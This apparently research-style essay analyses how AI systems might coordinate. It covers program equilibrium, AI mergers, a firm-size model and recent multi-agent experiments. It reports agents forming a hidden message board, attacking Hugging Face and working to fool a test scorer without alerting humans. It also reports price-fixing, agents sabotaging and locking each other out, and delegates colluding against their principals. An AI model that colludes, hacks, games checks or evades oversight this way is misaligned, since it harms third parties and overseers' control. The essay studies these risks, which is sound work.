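No public evidence shows that an AI system mediated, negotiated or verified any of these agreements. Staff may well have used chatbots to draft documents, but nobody has reported that this changed the terms. The closest documented use is Goodfire's software, which analyses the inside of OpenAI's models to look for faults but can't show whether two companies are keeping an agreement. METR's findings at Anthropic do document that AI sped up the race.

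We can learn little from 2026 about how well coordination tools work, because the parties didn't try them and most don't yet exist in a form anyone would trust with stakes this high. The year is a better test of Davidson's other reasons for optimism. Having few parties helped, since six executives could sign the same page on one afternoon. Governments also have authority over companies, but this didn't slow development because the American government chose not to use it.

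The test covers less than a year in one unusual industry. AI developers earn money from the technology they were considering slowing, whereas a hospital deciding whether people or AI should draw up its rotas only buys it. The hospital might find restraint easier to accept, but it would have to reach agreement with far more competitors. Most of the pauses followed accidents or came from one company acting alone, so they don't show whether these companies would have kept an agreement if they had reached one.

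## Why AI systems may gain more from these tools than people do

An AI delegate that helps two governments reach an agreement may be able to reach agreements with other AI systems even more easily. Groups of AI systems could then outcompete groups of people in business and politics. There are several reasons to expect AI systems to have this advantage, though some depend on abilities that no current system has.

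### Copies that can share everything they know

A firm can copy an AI negotiator it already has, but it has to find or train another human expert. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) explains why human organisations become harder to run as they grow. People have limited attention and memory, and much of what they know is hard to put into words, so some of it is lost whenever one person passes work to another. Their career interests may also conflict with the organisation's aims. Copies of one AI model may avoid many of these problems. A copy can hand over its complete working state, including every document and intermediate step, and thousands of copies can try different approaches to a problem while sharing their results.

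Copies of an AI system don't always share a goal, though. They do if they all want a particular patient to recover, but if each wants its own client to win an auction, their goals conflict even though their instructions are identical. People's goals often conflict in this way because each person cares about their own status and survival. An AI system that cared only about how many paperclips existed would not mind which system made them, so its copies would share a goal.

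AI systems may also be easier to inspect. A foreign minister can't prove that she intends to keep a promise, but an AI system could reveal its code and its exact memory, or let another system run a copy of it in invented situations to see how it behaves. But a system able to choose what it reveals might show a harmless version of itself, and a system that always reveals everything may be easy to exploit.

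### Programs that read each other

Suppose the owners in the two-firm game don't choose directly whether to keep people in charge. Each submits a computer program, each program can read the other's text, and the programs' decisions are final. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proved that the firms can then cooperate even if they play only once. The idea is older, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it back to 1984. Each firm submits this program:

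- If the other firm's program is identical to this one, keep people in charge.
- Otherwise, hand over to AI.

If both firms submit this program, the texts match and each firm earns 3 points. If firm A submits anything else, the texts differ, so B's program hands over. A then earns 1 point if its own program hands over and 0 if it doesn't, both worse than 3. The same is true for B, so neither firm can gain by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*.

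In the ordinary game, A can hand over control while B keeps people in charge, which raises A's earnings from 3 to 4. Here A can't cheat without changing its program, and B's program reacts to the change before anyone has gained from it. The firms don't need a treaty body, a deposit or future dealings in which to punish each other. But they must choose the right programs, because two programs that always hand over control are also in equilibrium.

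Cooperation that depends on matching texts is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a programmer could end the cooperation by adding a comment that doesn't change what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) relies on logical proof instead, so the programs don't have to be identical. One program of this kind searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

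Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when two such programs meet and the length limit is generous enough, each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can also prove the statement. Nobody can exploit these programs, because they cooperate only after proving that the other side will, and their proof system proves only true statements.

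### Why neural networks don't yet qualify

Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Nobody knows how to use those numbers to prove that a system will keep a bargain. One sceptic compared AI systems reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. In 2022 *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* identified only one published study that had applied machine learning to program equilibrium. That study fixed the structure of the programs in advance and left only a few parameters to be learned.

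Checking whether two systems are identical is easier than proving what they will do. Two computers could compare hashes of their models' weights, but they would have to compare the models' instructions and memories as well, because copies that differ in these can behave differently. Each side would also need evidence that the files it had checked were the ones running.

AI systems could test each other without reading any code, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that this isn't always enough. If each side can change what its program does in the real game without changing anything the other side observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither side randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the two-firm game, that means both firms hand over. The result would apply to a system that behaves well in every test and cheats when the stakes are real, so tests deter cheating only if the system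 can't tell them from the real game.

Tennenholtz's result also requires the program's decision to be final. If A's owners can overrule their program after B's program has committed itself, B learns little by reading A's program. A delegate that answers to people can therefore promise only as much as those people can, unless they give up the power to intervene. AI systems acting for themselves would have no principal who might overrule them, which is perhaps the clearest reason to think they could gain more than people from the same technology.

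### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) started with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that some good deals will fail because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the combined company has to manage more people with their own aims.

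Two AI systems could avoid that last problem by building a third system to replace them. Economists describe an agent's goals with a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a score. The new system's utility function would be a weighted average of the two originals'. With equal weights, a plan that scores 8 for one original and 6 for the other would score 7 for the new system, which would prefer it to a plan that scores 10 and 2, for an average of 6. The originals would then transfer all their information and property to the new system. They would need to check its goals only once, while building it, and Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

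This could make the lottery for disputed land workable. The lottery failed because state A would attack if it lost, but if AI systems ran both states and had handed their armies to a jointly built successor, A's system would have no army to attack with. The successor would resemble a treaty-enforcing AI, except that it would also take over everything the two systems had been doing.

Dai thought that a society of AI systems might merge in this way until only one remained. People have no equivalent. In a later discussion, a commenter pointed out that noble families arranged marriages to avoid damaging conflicts, but the children of those marriages could still want something neither family had intended.

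In September, Dai (2008) showed in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that a simple merger could fail. Suppose one AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same share turned into staples. A merged system would have a 55 per cent chance of success if it pursued paperclips and 45 per cent if it pursued staples. If it gave the two goals equal weight, it would always pursue paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Choosing the goal by coin toss would give both AIs a chance, but a system that maximises the average score would never do this, because always pursuing paperclips scores higher.

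Different beliefs can cause the same trouble. Two AI systems find a safe whose contents are worth 3 points to each, and trying a combination uses up something worth 2 points. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 points from its own guess and would try it. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 points from it, and try neither, so both would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that AI systems might still agree to build a successor that broke the usual rules of rational choice, such as one that did toss the coin.

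### What merging would mean for people

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 and described two consequences in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. One concerns an argument by economist Robin Hanson, who compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws they used with people, which would give them a reason to uphold those laws. Dai objected that AI systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace with each other.

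That would be bad for the owners in Davidson's argument, who give up decisions and live on the income from their property. A commenter compared them to an indigenous nation that expected protection from whatever laws kept the peace among European powers. Those powers fought one another repeatedly and still divided up much of the world. The comparison also suggests that people could lose out even if AI systems don't coordinate especially well with each other.

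Dai's other consequence concerns AI that people can correct or switch off. Suppose a developer can correct system X, but nobody can correct system Y. If the developer could correct the system formed by merging X and Y, they could override Y's goals, so Y would probably refuse to merge. If the developer couldn't correct the merged system, the merger would end human control over X. A developer who wants to keep control therefore has to keep X out of such mergers, and X may lose to systems that are free to join them. This would be an alignment tax that grew as other AI systems got better at cooperating.

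The argument assumes that some AI systems are already beyond correction and own enough to be worth merging with. Dai also limits it to systems that are not correctable "in the same way". If X and Y both answered to the same human institution, their successor could too. But people would have to agree on that institution before systems like Y became common.

### Hanson's doubt, and other objections

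Hanson told Dai it seemed "implausible on its face" that AI would be vastly better at coordination. He had argued that many things besides goals affect coordination, and that agents with identical values could still coordinate poorly. Dai asked what those other things were, since he thought most real difficulties in coordination came from differences in values. Dai also argued more generally that designers can try many more kinds of mind than evolution has, that some of those minds will coordinate much better than people do, and that competition will favour them. He conceded that designers might have to sacrifice coordination for something they valued more.

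Imas and colleagues partly answer Dai's question, because limited attention and information lost between colleagues can hold back a team even when its members all want the same thing. So far, teams of AI copies have often coordinated badly, which supports Hanson's view that shared goals aren't enough. These results don't refute Dai's general argument, which is about what designers could eventually build, but that argument leaves open when the advantage would appear and how large it would be. Another participant expected cooperation to keep getting easier gradually, as it had over the past few centuries.

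Critics also questioned whether AI systems have goals that they could merge. A neural network may have no separate part that scores outcomes, so there may be nothing to average. Dai replied that two systems might isolate the relevant parts of their networks and combine those parts' outputs without writing the goals down. If they couldn't, they might still negotiate a compromise and train a successor to follow it. But they would then face the alignment problem themselves, because they would have to check that the training had worked. A system that couldn't solve that problem would risk handing everything it owned to a successor with goals that neither system wanted.

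AI systems may be harder to punish than people, whose bodies make it hard to hide from a government. Software that can copy itself anywhere might break an agreement and disappear, which could make AI systems worse than people at keeping promises. Merging into a successor would reduce the problem, because an original that has given up its factories and chips has few means left to break a promise. But it could secretly keep a copy of itself, which might later steal computing power or sabotage the successor.

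Finally, AI systems would still have to divide the gains. In a merger they would argue over the weights. Program equilibrium doesn't settle the division either. Tennenholtz shows that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the uneven two-firm game, each firm would still want the program that gave it the better payment. Dai thought enforcement was usually a bigger obstacle than bargaining. He gave the example of large companies, where everyone might gain if shirking and empire-building stopped, but nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

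AI systems might have one advantage over people in bargaining. If they could reliably read each other's goals, they could not misstate what a deal was worth to them, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would not apply. People who bargain through delegates would not gain the same advantage, because they can mislead their own delegates.

### A model of firms without a size limit

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ask what better coordination among AI systems would do to firms. Firms gain by dividing work among more people, but they lose time to meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims. In the simplest version of the model, a firm with m workers, human or AI, produces the following amount per worker:

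L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

L is the firm's *competence*, which measures how good its workers are at their tasks. The middle term is the gain from dividing work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. In the last term, y is the workers' average ability to coordinate. When y is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows. Output per worker is highest where the two effects balance, at a size of

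m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. If every worker became twice as competent, output would double but the best size would stay the same. Better coordination changes the best size itself:

| Coordination (y) | Best size (workers) | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 × L |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 × L |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 × L |

As y rises towards 1, each step adds more workers to the best firm size than the last, and at 1 the best size becomes infinite. Above 1, workers gain more from each other's work than they lose by dividing their attention, so a larger firm always produces more per worker. With y at 1.05, output per worker would be about 8.1 times L in a firm of 1,000 and 11.5 times L in a firm of a million. Imas and colleagues call AI with y above 1 "supercooperative". In a large enough market, one giant AI firm would end up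 producing almost everything, even if its AI systems were only moderately good at each task.

If people coordinate at 0.75 and AI systems at 0.95, a firm with equal numbers of both averages 0.85. Its best size is then about 11, compared with 6 for a firm of people alone, so the people gain from working with AI. But a firm made up only of AI has a best size of 34. Because coordination matters more as a firm grows, a growing firm has a reason to replace people. The model gives the opposite result when AI is highly competent but coordinates badly, and human coordinators can then earn more than human specialists.

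People's jobs can disappear gradually or all at once. In one example, a firm replaces its human specialists bit by bit as AI gets better at their tasks. In another, the AI's skills stay the same and only its coordination improves. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become cheaper than human firms and all twelve lose their jobs together. If real industries worked this way, tests of how well AI does individual tasks might give little warning to people trying to agree on limits.

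Imas and colleagues stress that these results "are not empirical forecasts" and admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc. It uses one number for each worker's ability to coordinate and averages those numbers across the firm. The wider model assumes competitive industries and AI copies that any firm can rent at a fixed price. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, limited capacity, rigid contracts and competition among AI suppliers to keep real firms from growing without limit. They also judge that current AI teams are still below the threshold. Even if AI teams cross it, people in the model can keep their jobs in markets too small for a giant firm.

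The model covers production, jobs and wages, but not political power. Its AI systems have no aims of their own, and it leaves out who would control the giant firm. Its results matter for the transfer of power only when combined with a further claim, such as Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people have influence partly because economies need their work. A giant firm would also change what people had to agree on, because it would have no competitors left to sign a pact with. Its owners could keep people in charge without losing customers, but everyone else would depend on the owners wanting to do so.

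### Coordinating for people, or at their expense

In an online exchange with the researcher Andrew Critch, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems is "very similar" to coordination among people. He thought helping existing people and institutions coordinate was generally more valuable than studying groups of interacting AI systems. Critch had described a future in which firms adopt less reliable AI because it is more capable, until even their shareholders can't collect the profits. Christiano replied that this would basically not happen if each AI system did what its own principal wanted. Critch thought AI coordination was a different kind of problem, and that technical inventions such as self-executing contracts could change how people cooperate too.

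Christiano's view is persuasive for aligned delegates. Two copies of one model that faithfully serve rival states inherit those states' disagreements, and neither can give way without its state's consent. The copies may exchange offers faster than human diplomats, but they share no aim that the states don't also share. But if training had given both copies the same unwanted goal, they would have a reason to work together against both states, as American and Chinese systems do through a secret bargain in the fictional *AI 2027*.

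The hospital and its nurses could face a small version of this. Suppose both sides use delegates that slightly prefer outcomes in which AI does more of the work. A pay cut in return for keeping the human manager would suit both sides, but both delegates report that no deal is possible, so the AI system takes over the rotas. Neither side can see the mistake, because each learns the other's position only through the delegates.

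The hospital and the nurses could each promise to reward their own delegate for exposing such a scheme. Each delegate would then be tempted to report the other, although both would better achieve their own goals if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which people want the players to defect. Duclaux and colleagues use the game this way to study *collusion*, which they define as coordination that serves the agents' own preferences and defeats the purpose people set them up for. In their experiments, programs that could learn more about each other cooperated more.

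So the transparency that would let loyal delegates trust each other could also help disloyal ones collude. The hospital and the nurses could use models from different developers, restrict what each delegate learns about the other, or have people read the delegates' messages, but they would lose some of the speed and trust that made the delegates worth using. They could also talk to each other directly before accepting that no deal was possible. That would be easy for one hospital but much harder for a firm whose delegates conduct thousands of negotiations a day.

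## How well AI systems coordinate with each other today

Teams of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) often do no better today than a single agent. Yet in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found one another and divided up work, and about 700 of them attacked another company. AI systems may therefore start cooperating in ways nobody wants before they become good at the teamwork their developers intend.

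### When a team does worse than one agent

The best-known failure rate for teams of language models comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Imas and colleagues report that the teams failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the 2025 paper's dataset contains 1,642 records of teams at work in seven software frameworks, with failures sorted into 14 kinds.

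Many of these failures had little to do with coordination. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), drawing on more than 200 records, attributes about 42 per cent of the failures to how developers had specified the task or the system, 37 per cent to problems between agents, and 21 per cent to poor checking of the results. A single agent given the same muddled instructions might have failed too, so we need to know how one agent does on the same tasks.

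Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers together.
- Centralised: one agent hands out the work and combines the results.
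- Decentralised: the agents debate as equals.
- Hybrid: one agent coordinates, but the others can also exchange some messages directly.

A team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with one agent on five of the six sets of tasks:

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 81% better | 57% better |
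| Web research | 32% | 9% better | 35% worse |
| Office work with software tools | 63% | 6% better | 11% worse |
| Repairing software | 52% | 2% worse | 15% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 39% worse | 70% worse |

These changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the worst Minecraft teams succeeded 17 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the single agent. Across all six sets and every kind of team, adding agents lowered scores by an average of only 0.3 per cent.

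Financial analysis suits a team of AI agents because the work splits into separate parts. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows news about regulation. Making a stone wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes only three steps: find the recipe, put the stone in place and craft the wall. A centralised team had one agent find the recipe, another check the supplies and a third craft the wall, although the third could have done everything itself. The messages between them used computing that a single agent would have spent on the task.

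Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams, compared with 4.4 times in centralised ones, where the coordinator could catch mistakes. They used records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra computing coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent. The agents in independent teams couldn't communicate, so the 17.2 figure reflects a lack of coordination more than bad coordination.

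A fixed budget is a fair way to compare methods, but a firm in a hurry could pay for more computing. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Swarm scaling* (2026) that output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much. Adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. Imas and colleagues point out that this probably understates the benefit of a team, because a team can finish sooner. Even so, the power is well below 1, the threshold for giant AI firms in their model.

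### What newer models have changed

Newer models have replaced all those Kim and colleagues used in their main tests, so the size of the losses may be out of date. Their ranking of team types seems more durable, since they report that it held for newer models they hadn't used to work it out. They also found that teams tend to help less as a single agent gets better, and tend to worsen results once an agent working alone succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Better models could therefore make teams less useful for some jobs, even if the models also got better at teamwork.

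Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models would be enough, writing that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if the structure is wrong (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that the models also matter a good deal. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. In the largest groups, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Two later models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad, even when the agents worked together better.

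In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Those groups relied on the facts everyone already knew, and their members either left out their private facts or didn't press them.

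Anthropic had more success with a job that agents could do without relying on each other. It gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computing and was free to search more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computing. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group found flaws that the separate agents had missed.

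Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, credits coordination among agents with less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs in AI. Imas and colleagues, who cite his estimate, also report that agents trained together easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the job. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, developers often get round such problems by fixing each agent's role in advance. Epoch AI expects developers to use teams of agents more anyway, because splitting up a task saves more time when the task is long. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to make agents better at working together, and this year's results may be a poor guide to what agents will be able to do in a few years.

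### The July message board

In July OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed signs of other agents, and began to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what followed. One agent started a message board, and more than 50 others joined within hours. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

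The agents developed a division of labour that nobody had designed. One became the main coordinator, sent out hundreds of assignments, and left others to pass on parts of the work. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. The agents made rules about who was in charge of a shared tool and how to tell others to stop, but they still sometimes came into conflict. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that the agent that started the board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran low.

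Some agents also risked their own chance of passing the test by running experiments that might give the others useful information. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and press them to volunteer. Such risk-taking fits Wei Dai's suggestion that AI systems might coordinate well because they don't put their own survival first. But METR's evidence doesn't show the agents' ultimate goals, and an agent that had given up on its own task had little to lose by helping the rest.

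METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to produce the answers the test required. But they believed the scorer would also read the records of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on ways to get around the check they expected. The board helped spread the mistake, because agents that had been there longer explained the supposed rule to newcomers.

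METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But by the end of the study period, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR found it hard to say how much coordinating helped them and how much it distracted them. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that agents can recruit and organise one another than that they do so efficiently.

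METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. METR's search found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human about hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour, and Platformer reports that none did.

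These numbers are somewhat uncertain. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long records. The 1,200 agents were also a small fraction of those in the test, and many of the rest may never have seen the board.

It was unusually easy for the agents to agree, because a trick that fooled the scorer for one of them would have worked for the others too. They had no gains to divide and little reason to bargain. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident. The incident is good evidence that agents working for one company can act together against its wishes, but much weaker evidence about whether the delegates of two rival states could settle a dispute.

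### Price-fixing and crowded queues

Anthropic tested agents with competing interests by having three to eight of them sell goods to the same customers. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize its own profit. In this kind of market, which economists call Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others until the price barely covers the cost. If they all agree to charge more, each can make a larger profit, but each is then tempted to undercut the rest.

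When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too. That may be right, but matching prices don't prove it, because fierce competition would also push all the sellers to the same price. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far above 10 the price stayed, which Anthropic doesn't report.

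An agent that fixes prices still serves its owner, who makes more money at the customers' expense. In the July incident, by contrast, the agents worked against the company running them. Making each agent more obedient to its owner might have prevented the July attack, but it would not protect customers from a price-fixing ring.

Agents that run on the same model can also coordinate without discussion, because they often make the same choice. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. This tendency could help sellers settle on one price, but it causes trouble when agents need to do different things. Anthropic also had agents submit jobs to a system that could process only a limited number. With no way to agree on turns, they flooded it with requests, some sending 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the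 system accepted 117 jobs.

The agents also did badly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could talk. They all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which reduced everyone's rewards. The agents were alike, but they could not check what the others were about to do, as Tennenholtz's programs could.

Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on rules might prevent failures like the overloaded queue. That seems sensible for sharing a limited resource, but sellers could also use the forum to fix prices, so whoever ran it would need to monitor what the agents agreed on.

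### Agents with conflicting instructions

The July agents had much the same goal, and the sellers could all gain by charging more. But a delegate that bargains for a union or a state will often meet another whose instructions conflict with its own. In the most similar of its experiments, Anthropic put three copies of one model on the same project. It told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and didn't tell the copies about one another.

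The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs, and disguised some of their own programs as someone else's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide.

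Newer models may therefore have made the most pessimistic results here out of date as well. But the Mythos models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. That does little harm in a test where somebody can restore the accounts. If two states had automated their armed forces, a truce that began after one side had disabled the other's defences would come too late to protect the losing side.

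The agents' best solution depended on all three working for the same experimenter, so that one person had the authority to choose the language for all of them. Rivals often have no such shared authority. Delegates of two competing firms would have to find terms that both firms could accept, and this experiment didn't test whether the agents could do that.

Agents working for different principals also fail in ways that a single company's team would not. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) notes that the teams Cemri and colleagues studied shared a coordinator and a workspace. Agents that keep their information private may never discover that another agent has the ability they need. This would be a problem for AI helpers looking for partners on people's behalf.

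A delegate also has to cope with lies. Anthropic had an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a set rate, and the agent could catch it only by noticing that its reports contradicted the others'. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. If an employer's delegate ran on a better model than a union's, the employer could mislead the union's delegate more easily than the union could mislead the employer's. In a negotiation between two parties, a delegate may also have no honest reports to check a lie against.

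### The missing comparison with people

None of these experiments gave the same task to groups of people, so they don't show whether AI systems coordinate better or worse than people do. In the test with the job candidates, for example, the AI systems' score of 36 per cent might be worse than people would manage, or about the same. Anthropic points out that human groups are also bad at this kind of problem, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

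Researchers could find out by giving the test to three kinds of group: four people, four people who each have an AI adviser, and four AI agents. An adviser might remind its user that nobody else had mentioned an important fact. If the advised groups scored close to the AI groups, that would support the view that AI can help human coordination keep up with coordination among AI systems. If the AI groups still scored much higher, people would have a reason to let them make group decisions.

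*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment, covers part of this comparison. According to Imas and colleagues, it found that individuals with AI help matched the quality of two-person human teams. That could save a firm from having to coordinate two employees. But doing well without a colleague is different from reaching an agreement with one, and the union and the employer can't do without each other in the same way.

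Imas and colleagues also want to measure how much a group's output grows as a developer adds identical copies of an AI system while keeping the computing per copy constant. They would repeat the measurement for each new generation of models. Kim and colleagues instead held total computing fixed, so each extra agent left less for the others. Their method suits a firm with a limited budget, but a firm that can rent as many chips as it likes needs the measurement Imas and colleagues propose.

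## Whether human coordination can improve fast enough

AI agents that obstruct one another today may cooperate much better in a few years, and so may people with better tools. An agreement to keep people in charge has to hold up as both improve. Better monitoring makes violations easier to detect, but the reward for violating the agreement also grows as AI improves.

### A pact that gets safer and then fails

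The numbers in this illustration are invented. Several states agree to keep human officers in charge of their armed forces. A state that secretly automates its forces gains 10 points in year zero and has a 60 per cent chance of escaping detection. If the others catch it, it keeps the gain but loses 40 points as a penalty. The gain doubles every year as AI improves, and the chance of escaping detection halves every year as monitoring improves. The pact meets the compliance condition as long as the chance of detection times the penalty is at least as large as the gain.

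| Year | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Gain from cheating | Does the pact hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 70% | 28 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 | 85% | 34 | 40 | No |
| 3 | 92.5% | 37 | 80 | No |

The pact fails in year two, although inspectors would by then catch 85 per cent of cheats. Even if they caught every cheat, the expected penalty would be only 40, while the gain from cheating has no limit. Perfect monitoring from the start would delay the failure by only one year. If monitoring never improved, the pact would fail in year one.

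The pact also looks safer shortly before it fails. The expected penalty exceeds the gain by 6 points in year zero and by 8 in year one, then falls 6 points short of it. A government that reviewed the pact after a year could reasonably conclude that monitoring was improving fast enough.

In practice, the gain would probably grow less smoothly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that wars involving smaller states could push those states to deploy AI hastily, though they consider this one of their more speculative arguments. If a war doubled the gain in year one from 20 to 40, the pact would fail a year early. It is also optimistic to assume that the chance of escape falls steadily, because AI could help cheats hide as well as help inspectors search.

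### What would keep the pact going

If nothing else changed, the penalty would have to be about 47 points in year two and 86 in year three, and then nearly double every year. Few governments could keep doubling their sanctions. But a penalty can grow without anyone raising it if whoever cheats loses something that AI is making more valuable.

Suppose the members share medicines, chips and other benefits of AI, and expel any state they catch cheating. If membership is worth 40 points in the first year and doubles every year, the expected penalty for cheating over three years is 16, then 56, then 136, while the gain from cheating is 10, then 20, then 40. The pact holds as long as these trends last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason membership might become so valuable. If cooperation safely produced enormous wealth, a state could get more from a modest share of it than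 it could expect from trying to win everything. But expulsion would not deter a state that expected cheating to make it strong enough to seize the benefits anyway.

The pact can also hold with a fixed penalty if inspectors catch cheats early enough to take the gain away. A cheat then keeps the gain only if it escapes, so it can expect 10 × 0.6 = 6 points in year zero, 20 × 0.3 = 6 in year one, and 6 in every later year. The expected penalty starts at 16 and rises towards 40, so a cheat always expects to lose more than it gains. This result depends on the chance of escape halving each year while the gain doubles. If the gain tripled every year instead, the expected gain would grow by half each year and overtake the expected penalty in year five.

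Early detection could therefore matter more than near-certain detection. Inspectors may have months to stop a forbidden training run, but only hours if a state has already built its automated forces and can remove the officers by changing a setting. So a pact might have to ban the preparations too.

### Whether gradual change gives people time

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson contrasts gradual disempowerment with coups and AI takeovers. People may recognise a coup or takeover too late, and powerful opponents will resist any attempt to stop it. A gradual process would let people see what was going wrong and use more capable AI to respond, so Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. He adds that if everyone were about to lose all their power, they would have a very strong reason to prevent it.

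Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument about coordination among AI systems. He expects some of them eventually to coordinate much better than people, but only after many small improvements. They would then gain power gradually and predictably, and people could pull back once they noticed the harm. He thinks people will probably hand over control when AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating, so people would never face a perfectly united group of AI systems while still in charge. He also expects laws to survive, because even powerful groups usually lose less by working within the law than by fighting.

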